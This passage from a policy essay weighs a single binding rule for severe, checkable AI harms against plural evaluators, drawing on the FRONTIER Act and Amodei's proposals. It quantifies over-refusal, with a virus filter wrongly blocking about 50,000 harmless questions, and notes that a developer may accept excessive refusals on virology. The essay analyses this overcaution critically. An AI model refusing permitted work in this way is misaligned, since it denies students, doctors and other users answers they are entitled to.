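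*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the pace of development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. They can see more than an outsider who tests a finished model, but they may come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside.

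Much of what these schemes need does not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal from OpenAI and found that it specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out the assessments. A law that removes existing checks before building new ones would leave fewer evaluators in the meantime.

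### One binding rule and many judges elsewhere

A mixed design would apply one binding rule to harms that are severe and checkable, and leave other questions to several evaluators. The harms must be severe because the case for a single rule is that one mistake could be irreversible, and checkable so that people with different values can agree on whether a model broke the rule.

Working instructions for a dangerous virus meet both conditions, since experts can test whether a model provides them and nobody needs to hear both sides. The doctor's dilemma doesn't meet either condition very well. Although individual patients can suffer badly, informed people disagree about what counts as the harm, so the case belongs with the plural evaluators, who can require a good account of each side.

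The claim that vaccines cause autism is harder to classify. It is checkable, and belief in it can lead to deaths, but the harm comes through many people's decisions rather than from one output. If legislators put it under the binding rule, they would set a precedent for including any false claim that influences behaviour. Plural evaluators could instead each require an accurate account of the evidence. A captured evaluator might not, so developers should have to satisfy most of the evaluators on such questions rather than just one.

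Applying the binding part also takes judgment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. A verifier has to estimate that risk before any incident happens. The bill's next test is whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Experts who agree on every probability could still disagree about that, because one might give more weight to faster medical research and another to avoiding a small chance of disaster. The rule can bind everyone, but applying it requires several assessors and a record of their disagreements.

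Even a narrow rule affects harmless answers near the boundary. Suppose one question in 100,000 seeks help with a dangerous virus, and a filter catches 99% of these while wrongly blocking 0.5% of other questions. Out of ten million questions, it will block 99 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, many of them perhaps from students and doctors. The bill's definition helps a little by excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. Blocking so many harmless questions may be justified for viruses, but the number grows with every subject that legislators add.

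### Who draws the boundary

Companies understand the risks well, but they also have money at stake in where the limits are set. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei proposed rules for the AI race while Anthropic was winning it. Amodei's proposals may still be right, but the objection is a reason for someone else to decide. Governments can have interests too, as the rules on ideological neutrality and socialist values show.

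Proposals already differ on which AI risks to cover. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, but does not list automated research separately. Neither list includes false or unpopular opinions, which makes both easier for people with different politics to accept.

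Elected legislators have the best claim to write the initial rule, because it will bind people who never agreed to it. They can also make it hard to change. The FRONTIER Act fixes the definition of catastrophic risk in law and lets the responsible official raise, but not lower, the size thresholds that bring developers under the Act. Emergency orders against a model lapse after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, and renewing a final order requires a fresh finding. These limits help keep a safety rule from gradually becoming a general standard for answers. They also slow the response to unforeseen dangers, which is Hashim's complaint about the rigidity of Anthropic's draft.

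Plural evaluation could help keep a binding rule within its proper limits if evaluators could challenge the rule as well as work outside it. The FRONTIER Act offers an expedited hearing to the developer whose model an order restricts. But a developer might not object to a rule that makes its model refuse too many questions about virology, since it might lose few customers as a result. A medical school whose students can no longer get answers would have a stronger reason to appeal.
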